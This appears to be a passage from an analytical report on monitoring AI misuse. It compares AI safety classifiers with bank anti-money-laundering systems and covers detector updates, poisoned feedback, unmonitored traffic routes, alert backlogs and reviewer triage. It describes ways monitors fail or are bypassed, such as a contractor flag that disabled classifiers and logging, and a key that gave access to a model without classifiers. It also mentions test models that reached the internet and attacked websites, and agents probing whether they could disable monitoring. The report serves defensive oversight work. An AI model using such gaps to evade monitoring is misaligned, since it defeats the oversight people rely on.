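A detector that learns a new attack may forget old ones, because training changes the same parameters that store what it learned before. Yang and colleagues limited this by freezing the original parameters and training a small number of added ones. After the updates, this detector had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 85% on ordinary safe and unsafe prompts, compared with 80% for a detector they retrained in full. It was slightly worse at learning, catching 90% of examples of the hardest new attack, while the fully retrained detector caught 100%.

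They also updated one detector through all ten attacks in sequence, testing it on each attack just after training on that attack. It caught every test example, and they conclude that it remembers earlier attacks. But these tests can't show whether it still recognised the first attack after learning the tenth. A company can easily check for this kind of forgetting by keeping a fixed collection of old attacks and harmless requests, never training on it, and testing every new version on it before release.

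The second danger is that the monitor is trained on its own mistakes, as the JailbreaksOverTime detector was when it started with too little data. Swanda and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the share of harmless examples with wrong labels must be lower than the false positive rate the company wants. If a company wants to flag only 1 harmless request in 1,000 but has mislabelled 1 in 100 of its harmless examples as attacks, it is teaching the classifier to flag more harmless requests than the company can tolerate. Banks have a related problem. If investigators have looked harder at some groups of customers, a model trained on their findings will direct them to the same groups, and the new findings will seem to confirm the pattern.

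Labels from another model aren't always harmful. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on scores from a larger classifier, and it did about as well as with the original labels. But their examples came from the written constitution, so they already knew what each was supposed to be. When a monitor labels live traffic, the correct labels aren't known in advance. The Dutch Banking Association thinks banks can rarely automate the whole refresh, mainly because reliable labels arrive late and retraining alone doesn't guarantee that the model still covers every risk.

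Attackers can also poison the feedback. If a company retrains on users' appeals and complaints, attackers can submit misleading ones to make a kind of attack look harmless or to get harmless users blocked. Faster updates make this worse because they leave less time to notice. AdaptiveGuard's tests don't cover poisoned feedback, as every prompt in the updates was a genuine attack. The obvious protection is to have a person review reports before they enter the training data. Cisco's analysts do this, and Anthropic reviews the possible jailbreaks that outside researchers submit for Fable 5. Sharma and colleagues also took their harmless examples from contractors instead of users' conversations, so attackers have no way to add anything to that part of the training data.

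The most visible failure is a new version that suddenly blocks legitimate users, but an average refusal rate can hide it. If a system refuses 0.05% of all requests, and all those refusals fall on the 1% of requests about chemistry or biology, it refuses 5% of the requests in those fields. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more for chemistry questions than for others, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, used alone, flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did. Banks can compare false positive rates between groups of customers, and AI companies should compare them between professions and languages before each release.

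Much of this damage comes from blocking rather than flagging. A company can move faster if a new rule only sends cases for review at first, and starts blocking once the company knows how many harmless users the rule catches. For biological weapons, it is probably right to block from the start and apologise later to any harmless users affected.

The speed of an update should depend on how much it can break. A company can release a narrow signature as soon as it has checked the signature against stored traffic, because it can withdraw it just as quickly. A retrained classifier should get days or weeks of testing. A yearly refresh like a bank's would be too slow, given how much worse the JailbreaksOverTime detector got in nine months. Updating within seconds, as AdaptiveGuard does, is too fast for changes that nobody has checked.

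### Should a new model wait for its monitor?

A new model needs new probes and perhaps lower thresholds from the first day, so the company has to do part of the update before release rather than wait for misuse to appear.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company prepared stronger safeguards against catastrophic misuse while its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require them. The safeguards were ready when it released its next model, Claude Opus 4.

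By November 2026, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in an essay that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Johnson's article conflates this pause with a six-week delay that Amodei announced in the same essay, but the two decisions are separate. The delay applies to training, according to Lotz (2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), whereas the release pause applies to models that already exist and lasts until the classifiers improve.

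As with thresholds, waiting another week makes sense if the harm a better monitor would prevent is greater than the benefit people would get from using the model that week. If attackers can get an equally capable model with weaker safeguards from a rival, the pause mainly hurts honest customers. Waiting is also pointless if the monitor isn't improving.

Amodei responds to the point about rivals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), arguing that other companies copy responsible practices once these help Anthropic recruit. This may be true, but his evidence is his own experience of hiring, and a job candidate's good opinion is a small reward compared with the revenue from a new model.

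The better argument for waiting is that some mistakes can't be undone. A company loses little by improving its spam filter after release, but it can't take back instructions for a weapon once a model has given them. Anthropic's pause applies to general release, so a company following the same rule could still offer the model to a small number of customers it has checked. Their conversations would also show how the new classifiers behave on real work.

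The passage Johnson quotes doesn't specify what standard the classifiers have to meet. When the pause ends, people outside Anthropic will need to know that standard to tell whether the monitor has improved or the company has accepted a lower standard.

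## What happens when some traffic is never monitored?

Even a perfect classifier can't catch misuse in traffic that never reaches it. Coverage is the share of traffic that passes through the monitor at all, but recall depends on the share of *misuse* that does. If this share is *m*, and the monitor catches a share *r* of the misuse in the traffic it checks, then

recall for the whole company = *m* × *r*

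The AI company in the earlier example has 100 cases of misuse a day and a monitor that catches 90% of them. Suppose 4% of its traffic now bypasses the monitor. If misuse is as common there as elsewhere, the company catches about 86 cases instead of 90. But if people who want to do harm discover the gap and move half of the misuse there, the company catches only 45 cases, even though it still monitors 96% of its traffic. It would notice only a drop in true alerts, which it could easily mistake for a drop in misuse.

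### TD Bank

TD Bank is the tenth-largest bank in the United States. It made no substantive update to its transaction monitoring system from at least 2014 through 2022, according to the US Department of Justice's criminal charges against its parent company, *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024). Between January 2018 and April 2024, the system checked only about 8% of transactions, leaving the other 14.6 billion, worth $18.3 trillion, unmonitored. The bank admitted the main facts in the department's *Statement Of Facts*, part of its plea agreement.

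Coverage by value was 26%, because the unmonitored payments averaged about $1,250 and the monitored ones about $5,000. The choice of unit can make the same monitor's coverage look three times as high. An AI company could similarly choose to measure coverage by users, conversations or tokens.

TD Bank did not monitor any domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that carries many American salaries and bill payments. It also left out most cheques, transfers between accounts at the bank and many other types of payment. Some exemptions are reasonable. A salary that arrives from the same employer every month is unlikely to be drug money, and every extra alert takes up staff time. But in 2008 TD Bank began limiting what it screened, and it never systematically reviewed those decisions.

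New products widened the gap. In April 2017 the bank began offering Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, and its customers went on to transfer over $75 billion through it. The bank did not screen any Zelle payments until March 2020. That August it added them to two existing rules for wire transfers, which flagged customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But Zelle limited customers to $10,000 in any 30 days, so they could rarely trigger these rules. In 2021, executives told the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, that they were monitoring Zelle.

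The gap that helped launderers most was probably in cash monitoring. Around 2011, TD Bank switched off several rules on large cash transactions by businesses, intending to adjust the thresholds and bring the rules back, but they stayed off until late 2022. During that time, Da Ying Sze and his associates moved about $474 million through the bank, sometimes depositing over a million dollars in cash in a day. Sze had tried many banks and said he laundered most of his money at TD Bank because its policies were by far the most permissive. He also gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards, so the missing rules don't explain everything. Still, his choice of bank is good evidence that misuse moves towards gaps in monitoring. He and two other networks moved over $670 million in total, counting only the schemes that the authorities uncovered.

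Many people at the bank knew about the gaps. In 2012 staff raised the risk rating of clearing-house payments, largely because nobody monitored them, and proposed new rules, but an executive rejected the proposal. Another employee tried and failed in 2019 and 2020. In 2021 a manager in the bank's anti-money laundering group, asked what "the bad guys" thought of the bank, replied, "Easy target". Internal auditors and three outside consultants also criticised the monitoring system. The regulator told the bank in 2015 to monitor its high-risk customers more closely. At three annual examinations in a row, the bank said it was developing new rules for those customers, but it never introduced them.

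The main reason for all this was money, as executives expected every department to keep the same budget from year to year, a policy known inside the bank as the "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on anti-money laundering work in the United States in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. At a budget meeting in August 2019, managers postponed a project to develop new rules because it meant "new data and a lot of work effort", and the bank never completed it. Almost all of the few changes it did make reduced the number of alerts. The bank has to pay for reviewing an alert straight away, but a missed launderer costs it nothing until the authorities find out.

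In 2013 the authorities had already penalised TD Bank $37.5 million for failing to report about $900 million of suspicious activity in time. The penalty was evidently too small to change the bank's priorities. In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay the Justice Department and regulators about $3 billion, roughly 80 times as much.

### Commonwealth Bank

Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) lost monitoring coverage by accident. According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Chief Executive Officer of the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre* (2018), an error in merging data from two of the bank's systems left some fields empty in the software that looks for financial crime. As a result, the software raised too few alerts or none for 778,370 accounts between October 2012 and October 2015. AUSTRAC, the Australian regulator that brought the case, gives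 the same number of accounts, while CBA's own announcement (2018) mentioned only "a number of accounts". Nobody can work out how many transactions went unmonitored.

A separate error affected the reports that Australian banks must file on cash payments of A$10,000 or more. In 2012 the bank introduced machines that count cash and credit it to an account immediately. People could use them anonymously and send the money abroad at once. When the bank introduced a new transaction code for cash deposits, it did not update the software that was supposed to find and report large ones. Over almost three years, it failed to report 53,506 payments on time, worth about A$625 million. About A$17.5 million of this was linked to police investigations of money laundering syndicates. The bank noticed the error only when AUSTRAC pointed out anomalies in its reports.

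About 95% of the reports due from the machines were late. Because the other 5% kept arriving, a check that only looked for reports stopping entirely would have found nothing wrong.

The court accepted that the bank had not broken the law deliberately, but still imposed a penalty of A$700 million. Of this, A$100 million was for the monitoring failure and A$125 million for the late cash reports.

### Anthropic's contractors

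In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a similar accident with its classifiers for biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had no working classifiers on its human-feedback platforms, where people hired through outside vendors talk to models and judge their answers. The gap lasted about eleven months, from the release of the first models with these safeguards in May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

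The whole gap came from one flag, which Anthropic meant only for internal use but which the contractors' traffic carried. The flag turned off blocking, which can make sense for employees who need to test what a model can do. But it also turned off logging, so harmful traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Finding that traffic later would have required going back to the raw transcripts.

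The contractors were not a low-risk group. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than just rate a fixed set of answers. Vendors, not Anthropic, vetted them, and many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, for example as a red-teamer, someone paid to try to make the model misbehave.

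In another incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological content. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip. A company therefore has to consider ways of accessing its models that it never intended to allow.

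Anthropic published its previous risk report in February 2026, while the classifiers were still off for the contractors. In it, the company rated the risk as very low without considering the human-feedback platforms. It has since raised its rating for that period to low.

### Looking back at old traffic

In a lookback, a company re-examines old traffic that it did not monitor, or monitored badly. Anthropic could do this because it still had the transcripts. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message that people had sent in the affected period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, 378 came from red-teaming, and the remaining 62 came from neither.

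Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have served either harmful or legitimate purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is fairly reassuring about the 62, but less so about the red-teaming, where an attacker working as a contractor could most easily have hidden. If 20 of the 378 transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them nearly one time in five. Reading the other 348 would have been a small job compared with scanning 133 million exchanges. The result also depends on Sonnet 5's recall, because the people checking its work read only transcripts that it had flagged.

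A lookback can also miss some of the data it is meant to cover. In 2026 Anthropic searched its records of safety tests for cases in which a model had got onto the internet and attacked real websites. That search concerned the models' own behaviour, not misuse by customers, but it shows how easily a company can overlook part of its data. The first search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents.

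Even a thorough lookback happens after the AI has answered, when the company can no longer withhold the answer. The company can also review only the conversations it has kept, so deleting them early to protect users' privacy limits what a lookback can cover.

The contractor lookback did not restore Anthropic's confidence in its coverage. The company wrote that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that this is the main worry, because such mistakes tend to last a long time and affect a lot of traffic. If someone told him they had got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found an unmonitored route rather than a jailbreak. Rein and Kaufman (2026) spent three weeks at OpenAI examining how much of its own AI agents' activity the company monitored and whether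 the agents could disable the monitoring. They found several new vulnerabilities, reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*.

### Controls that find gaps

Managers at TD Bank knew what the system left out and accepted it, while nobody at Commonwealth Bank or Anthropic seems to have known about the gaps there. Technical checks can find gaps that nobody knows about, but making a company pay to close a gap takes a board, a regulator or someone else who can overrule the people in charge of the budget.

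The most basic check is an inventory of every route to the model. It should cover the app, the service for developers, and access by contractors, employees, outside testers and through any cloud company that resells it. For each route, the company needs to know which monitors run, roughly how much traffic there is and who is responsible. The company should build the inventory from the records of the computers that run the model, because a list written from memory will probably omit the same routes people forgot to monitor, as happened with Anthropic's February report.

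The company can then reconcile its counts, much as an accountant compares a firm's books with its bank statements. The servers that run the model process every request, so they have a complete count that doesn't depend on the monitor. The table shows a made-up day at the AI company from the earlier example. Contractors account for 400,000 of its 10 million conversations, close to the average daily number of exchanges in Anthropic's gap.

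| Route | Conversations served | Conversations monitored | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | 7,000,000 | 6,999,000 | 99.99% |
| Developers | 2,600,000 | 2,599,500 | 99.98% |
| Contractors | 400,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 9,598,500 | 95.99% |

The separate rows make the problem obvious, whereas someone who saw only the total might attribute the missing 4% to technical faults. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the disclosures, proposes a stricter version in which an independent service issues a receipt for each request before letting it through. Software later checks that the records of what went in and what came out match. The receipt also records the settings in force, which would help the company find requests that carried the wrong flag.

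Another control is an alarm for a monitor that has gone quiet. If a working monitor raises *λ* alerts a day on average, and they arrive independently, the chance of a day without any is

*e*^(−*λ*)

Suppose a biological weapons classifier flags 1 in 100,000 conversations. The contractors' 400,000 conversations a day should then produce about four alerts. A day without alerts would happen by chance about once every 55 days, so a single one is little cause for concern. The chance of three specific days in a row without alerts is about 1 in 160,000, so if that happens, somebody should check whether the classifier is running.

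An alarm of this kind takes few resources, but it needs an expected number of alerts for each route. An alarm triggered only by a fall in alerts would have missed Anthropic's gap, because the classifiers had never run on the contractors' traffic and the number of alerts had been zero from the start. A single alarm for the whole bank would also have failed at TD Bank, because the 8% of transactions the bank did monitor kept producing alerts.

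Traffic can also pass through a monitor that can't flag it. After August 2020, TD Bank could have counted its Zelle payments as monitored, although the rules hardly ever applied to them. Commonwealth Bank's transactions may also have reached its software with the important fields empty. A company can find empty fields by counting them. To find a rule that can't fire, it can send a known violation through each route and check whether an alert reaches a reviewer, as the commentary also recommends.

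Blocking and logging need separate switches. Red-teamers have to see what the model would say without its safeguards, but the company can still score and record their conversations. About 95% of the transcripts flagged in Anthropic's lookback came from its own teams or from red-teaming, and a reviewer would soon tire of such alerts. Labelling this traffic and giving it a lower priority solves most of that problem without turning off logging. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls the company is building to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards.

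Finally, every exemption should have an expiry date, after which monitoring resumes unless a named person renews the exemption. TD Bank meant to switch off its cash rules for a limited time, but they stayed off for about 11 years. An expiry date after three months would have turned them back on or made somebody explain why they should stay off. The renewal form should include how much traffic the exemption covers, since an exemption that was harmless when a product was new may cover billions of dollars a few years later.

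TD Bank's executives often turned down proposals to monitor more, so they might have renewed every exemption anyway. But every few months someone would have had to sign off on billions of unmonitored payments, which is harder than leaving a 2008 decision in place.

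## How many reviewers are needed, and what do floods of alerts do to them?

Closing a gap in monitoring produces more alerts that somebody has to review. TD Bank's managers resisted new rules partly for this reason. The cost of the extra reviews is easy to estimate and can be very large.

### From alerts to staff

The AI company in the earlier example gets about 10,090 alerts a day, of which 90 are real. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, that is about 1,680 hours of work a day, or 240 reviewers working seven hours each. The company needs that many at work every day of the year, but each person works only about 220 days after weekends, holidays and sick days, so it would have to employ about 400.

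Because nearly all the alerts are false, halving the false positive rate would also halve the number of reviewers needed each day, to about 120. Catching all 100 cases of misuse instead of 90 would add less than two hours of work.

The ten minutes per alert is a guess, and the number of reviewers needed is proportional to it. The 19 American banks in the Bank Policy Institute survey had over 14,000 compliance staff and reviewed 16 million alerts in a year. That is about five alerts per employee per working day, compared with 42 for a reviewer in the example. Many of the employees presumably had other duties, so the real difference is smaller. Still, a bank's reviewer may have to study months of payments or wait for a customer to reply. An AI company's reviewer can read a short conversation in a minute, but may need hours for a session in which an AI agent ran hundreds of commands. A company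 should time its reviews separately for each kind of alert before deciding how many people to hire.

### When alerts arrive faster than people can review them

Suppose the company is 26 reviewers short of the 240 it needs, so it can handle only 9,000 alerts a day. The backlog grows by 1,090 alerts a day and passes 32,000 within a month. If reviewers take the oldest alerts first, a new alert waits nearly four days by then, and more than six weeks after a year. The reviewers' daily output doesn't reveal the problem, because it stays at 9,000 alerts.

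Block, the company behind the payment service Cash App, fell behind in this way. Its unreviewed alerts rose from about 18,000 in 2018 to over 169,000 by 2020, according to the *Consent Order* (2025), Block's settlement with New York's financial regulator, NYDFS. If the rise took two years, Block fell short by only about 200 reviews a day. It had failed to predict how many alerts Cash App's new customers would cause, and it had introduced new monitoring tools that produced more alerts. A company that improves its detector without hiring people to review the extra alerts may therefore end up with a worse monitor.

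Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days to recommend whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). Between February 2021 and September 2022, the average time from alert to SAR was 129 days, and investigations took an average of 70 days just to start. Delays matter less at an AI company that blocks dangerous answers, but if a ban depends on human review, a similar delay would leave someone planning an attack with a working account for about four months.

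In November 2021, customers of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made 25 times as many transactions as in January 2020, and by the end of the year the company had a backlog of over 100,000 unreviewed alerts, according to NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2023). Coinbase hired more than 1,000 outside contractors to "burn through" them, and in April 2022 it told the regulator that the backlog was gone.

Much of the work was poor. Coinbase's training was not designed for so many people, it didn't properly track who attended, and at first it had no way to check the contractors' own quality control. An outside firm later examined samples from three contractors that had together cleared about 73,000 alerts, and more than half of the sampled alerts failed. In a sample of 186 alerts of one kind from one contractor, 96% failed. Coinbase decided to review about 52,000 alerts again.

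A failed check doesn't always mean that a criminal got away, because a reviewer can reach the right decision for bad reasons. But NYDFS did find signs of money laundering, drug trafficking and child sexual abuse material among the cases delayed by the backlog. The contractors also made the problem harder to see, because managers can count a backlog of 100,000 alerts, but a wrongly closed alert looks the same as a correctly closed one.

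### What rare cases do to people

Even reviewers who aren't rushed may miss real cases, because they see so few. At 42 alerts a day and a precision of 0.9%, a reviewer in the example sees a real case about once every three working days. Alert fatigue is the decline in care and accuracy that sets in when most alerts are false.

The best evidence comes from studies of how people search images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 study in which Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%. The share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

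Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could still tell them from other things just as well, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one. The shift was very large, at about 1.8 standard deviations, though this is probably an overestimate because smaller studies found larger effects, which may mean that studies with weaker results went unpublished. Professionals showed no significant advantage over novices. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, likewise found that security professionals fail to detect fake identity cards when the fakes are rare.

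The most relevant experiment took place in a hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old breast scans into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of the scans showed cancer, but they were added slowly enough that only about 1% of all the scans the radiologists read did, close to the precision in the example. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 scans in one sitting of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

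The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their normal work and 12% in the study session. Every cancer that the group had missed in the clinic was found in the session by at least one of the six radiologists, and nearly half were found by all six, so these cancers were visible. False alarms rose from 20% to 27% in the session, though this could be due to chance. The two settings differed in ways other than the number of cancers, but the radiologists had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed the patients were waiting for a result. The images also carried marks from cancer-detection software, so such marks don't necessarily prevent these misses.

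People easily miss a rare type of target even when targets in general are not so rare. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who sees fraud every week and a biological weapons case once a year may be similarly prone to missing the weapons cases, which matter most.

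None of these experiments tested people who review bank alerts or conversations with an AI. The Coinbase evidence comes from financial reviewers, but they were rushed and badly trained, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rarity. There is some evidence from text. When people worked through 300 emails, cyberattacks were more likely to succeed if they made up 1% of the messages than if they were more common.

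Feedback may also change which mistakes reviewers make. Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. When people sort items into categories without such feedback, they can instead start to include borderline items as clear examples become rare. Reviewers of AI misuse seldom find out whether they were right, and deciding whether a request to scan a network is an attack is more like sorting than searching. They might therefore ban more innocent users instead of missing more guilty ones. The evidence from radiologists suggests that misses are the greater danger, because they had no immediate feedback in the clinic either, but the 30% figure may not apply to misuse reviewers.

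### Sending reviewers fewer and better alerts

Telling people to look harder or more slowly has rarely helped them find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists several methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forced delays and searching in pairs. The only one that increased detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts of common targets with feedback, and it also caused more false alarms. Other researchers used eye tracking to show people which parts of an image they had not looked at yet, but this didn't help.

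It makes more sense to change what reviewers receive, most simply by having them review alerts in order of score instead of arrival. In the earlier table of thresholds, 2,090 of the 10,090 alerts score above 0.9, and these contain 70 of the 90 real cases. About 50 reviewers could read them all. The other 190 reviewers in the example read the remaining 8,000 alerts to find 20 more cases, which may still be worth it if each case does enough harm. If the company is short of staff, ranking also ensures that the unread alerts are the least suspicious ones. A company that can review 9,000 alerts a day would leave about three real cases unread each day, compared with about ten if it ignored the scores.

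Banks report that better models improve the quality of alerts. CPA Canada's *Anti-money laundering can benefit from AI—to a certain extent* reports that BMO, a large Canadian bank, has moved 50–60% of its rule-based monitoring to machine learning or other advanced analytics. A BMO managing director said this had raised productivity to about 25–35%. Banks often use "productivity" to mean the share of alerts that prove worth pursuing. If he meant that, BMO does much better than the American banks in the 2017 survey, which filed a SAR for about 4% of their alerts. But this is the bank's own figure, and he didn't explain how BMO calculated it.

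Merging related alerts can save even more time. Block once filed a single suspicious activity report (SAR) about 91 people who held 16,811 accounts and had made 19,518 transactions worth $1.6 million in total, or about $82 each. If each account had raised its own alert, one person spending ten minutes on each would have needed 400 working days, and most of the payments would have looked harmless on their own. But a reviewer who misjudges a merged case may wrongly clear or ban thousands of accounts at once.

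Specialists can help partly for the same reason ranking does. Suppose 500 of the 10,090 alerts concern biology and five of these are real. A reviewer working through the general queue sees a real biology case about once in every 2,000 alerts. A biologist who reads only the biology alerts sees one in every 100, and is also better able to tell a dangerous question from a student's homework.

### Planted cases, rotation and rewards

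Airports in many countries test screeners with software that projects a fictitious gun or bomb onto the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener spots it, the software immediately reveals that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take extra training. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also make people better at finding real ones.

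Student participants looked for a letter T among Ls. A tenth of the 250 real images contained a T, as did all 50 images the researchers planted among them. With the planted images, participants found more of the real targets and raised hardly any more false alarms. In a later version with eye tracking, the share they found rose from 68% to 76%. A further experiment suggested that planted images help mainly by making targets seem more common, and that the feedback matters less.

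The main limitation appeared when participants had to look for both Ts and Os. If all the planted targets were Ts, people got better at finding Ts, but their ability to find Os didn't improve or significantly worsen. For a misuse monitor, test cases copied from last year's misuse will therefore mostly help reviewers find the same kinds of misuse. Whenever a company writes a typology for a new kind of misuse, it should also write test cases of that kind for its reviewers.

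Planting enough cases to make misuse seem more common would be expensive. In the example, the company would have to plant about 1,000 cases a day to raise the share of real-looking cases from 0.9% to 10%, and employ 24 more reviewers at a time to read them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. But double reading doubles the work, and Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on it as mixed.

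Planted cases are easier to justify for measuring reviewers, because far fewer are needed and the company knows the right answer to each. Evans and colleagues suggest using their method for routine checks in hospitals. They gave each scan a fictitious name and number, and the system revealed the test only when a radiologist tried to file an abnormal result. An AI company would need a similar safeguard so that no test case leads to a call to the police. It should plant harmless cases too, because reviewers who flag everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

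Some indirect evidence supports rotating reviewers between queues. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport screeners examined five sets of X-rays, with many banned objects in the fourth and few in the others. They did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. A company might get the same benefit by having reviewers spend part of each day on a queue with many real cases. It is less clear how long the improvement lasts, so the company would have to test this on its own reviewers.

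How reviewers are paid can also affect how well they find misuse. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when these earned a larger reward than common ones, although rarity still affected them more than the reward did. A company that pays reviewers by the number of alerts they close encourages carelessness, because a careless decision earns as much as a careful one and takes less time. Paying only for real cases would give reviewers a reason to find misuse where there is none. A better basis for pay is accuracy on planted cases, including both misuse and harmless activity.

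### Letting AI do the first review

AI now does much of the work that the 240 reviewers in the example would do. Triage models trained on alerts that people have reviewed automatically close a bank's least suspicious alerts. No model is perfect, so the Dutch Banking Association wants banks to decide explicitly how much suspicious behaviour they are willing to miss.

AI companies rely on triage even more than banks do. In Anthropic's lookback at its contractors' traffic, for example, Claude read 133 million exchanges and staff read 92 transcripts.

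Triage loses some real cases, but reviewers may still find more of them overall. The second filter from the earlier example dismisses 99% of the false alerts and keeps 95% of the true ones. Suppose reviewers miss the same share of real cases as the radiologists did, 30% when real cases are rare and 12% when about half of what they see is real.

| | Without triage | With triage |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts for people to review each day | 10,090 | about 186 |
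| Reviewers at work | 240 | 5 |
| Real cases among the alerts | 90 | 85 or 86 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 46% |
| Real cases that reviewers miss | 30% | 12% |
| Real cases that reviewers find | 63 | 75 |

On these assumptions, reviewers find 12 more cases a day with triage, even though the filter discards four or five. The company would do better without the filter only if it lost more than about a fifth of the real cases. The radiologists' figures may not apply to misuse reviewers, but an effect in the same direction is plausible, and five people can review 186 alerts much more carefully than 240 people can review 10,000.

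As with updates, the company should check the results separately for each kind of harm. If four of the 90 real cases concern biology, a triage model could close all four and still keep over 95% of the real cases. For the rarest and most dangerous kinds of harm, the company could have people read every alert.

Wrong labels are a danger here too. If a company trained a triage model on the 73,000 alerts that Coinbase's three contractors cleared, the model would learn to close many alerts that deserved an investigation. A company should check the quality of past reviews before using them as training data, especially reviews done during a large backlog.

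The detector and the triage model may also make the same errors, for example because the company built both from the same language model. If the triage model flags the same innocent conversations as the detector and dismisses only 90% of the false alerts instead of 99%, the company needs 26 reviewers instead of five. Missing the same misuse does no extra damage during triage, because a case the detector misses never reaches the triage model. It becomes dangerous when the company uses the triage model to check traffic that the detector did not flag. The triage model will miss the same cases, and the company may conclude that its detector misses nothing.

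Reviewers can copy the model's errors too, because people tend to accept a computer's judgement without checking it properly, which is called automation bias. If reviewers first see the model's summary and the words "probably harmless", they may check whether the summary sounds reasonable instead of reading the conversation. One precaution is to have them record their own decision before they see the model's. Another is to plant cases with deliberately wrong model verdicts and count how many reviewers notice.

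The company also needs people to read a sample of the alerts that the triage model closed, which is probably the hardest job. In the example, the model closes about 9,900 alerts a day, of which four or five are real, or about one in 2,200. Twenty reviewers could check 840 of them a day and would see a real one about every three days, so each reviewer would see one, on average, only once in more than 50 working days. Players of the baggage game found only 27% of targets that were about this rare, so planted cases are most valuable here. Without them, the company can't tell whether reviewers found nothing because the triage model works or because they had stopped expecting to find anything.

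### What the remaining reviewers have to read

Triage also makes the work more disturbing. In the example, each reviewer sees a real case about every three days without triage, but about 17 a day with it, because five reviewers share 85 or 86 real cases. That may be an improvement for someone who investigates fraud, but not for someone who reads about child abuse or planned murders. A bank investigator who suspects that a customer is buying abuse material sees a list of payments, whereas an AI company's reviewer may have to look at the material itself.

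Some of this exposure is avoidable. In principle, nobody has to open a file that matches the fingerprint of known child abuse material, and most of Anthropic's reports to NCMEC come from such matches. For new material, software can blur images, turn off sound or show a reviewer only the passage that matters. The company can also limit how many hours a day anyone spends on the worst categories, and let reviewers move to another queue without losing pay. Protecting reviewers from harm is reason enough to adopt these measures, but they should also make the monitor more effective, because reviewers who dread what they may find have a reason to close an alert early.

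Five reviewers are therefore too few, even if five is enough for the number of alerts. They couldn't cover nights and weekends, and they would be unlikely to include experts in biology, cyberattacks and the languages that users write in. With 30 reviewers at work, an eighth of the original 240, a company could limit each reviewer's exposure to about three real cases a day and assign people to check closed alerts.

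An AI company also has to give its reviewers a reason to stay. In a large bank, reviewers can work their way up from obvious false alarms to difficult investigations. If an AI company automates the first level of review, it removes the work that teaches future investigators what ordinary traffic looks like. It could instead train new reviewers on old alerts with known answers. It could also let experienced reviewers write typologies and test cases, since the people who have read the most misuse are likely to be the first to recognise a new kind.

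## How can institutions share what they learn about new misuse?

When a reviewer at one company first recognises a new kind of misuse, the people behind it may already be using several other companies' services. Those companies can discover the misuse themselves, or the reviewer's company can tell them. It could share four kinds of information, listed in this table from least to most sensitive.

| Information | Example from a bank | Example from an AI company |
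|---|---|---|
| Typologies | Students receive money from strangers and pass it on within a day | Users divide a hacking project among several accounts |
| Technical indicators | Internet addresses, device identifiers | The same, plus malware fingerprints and the text of jailbreaks |
| Names of suspects | Customers and companies | Account holders and their payment details |
| Raw data | Payments | Conversations |

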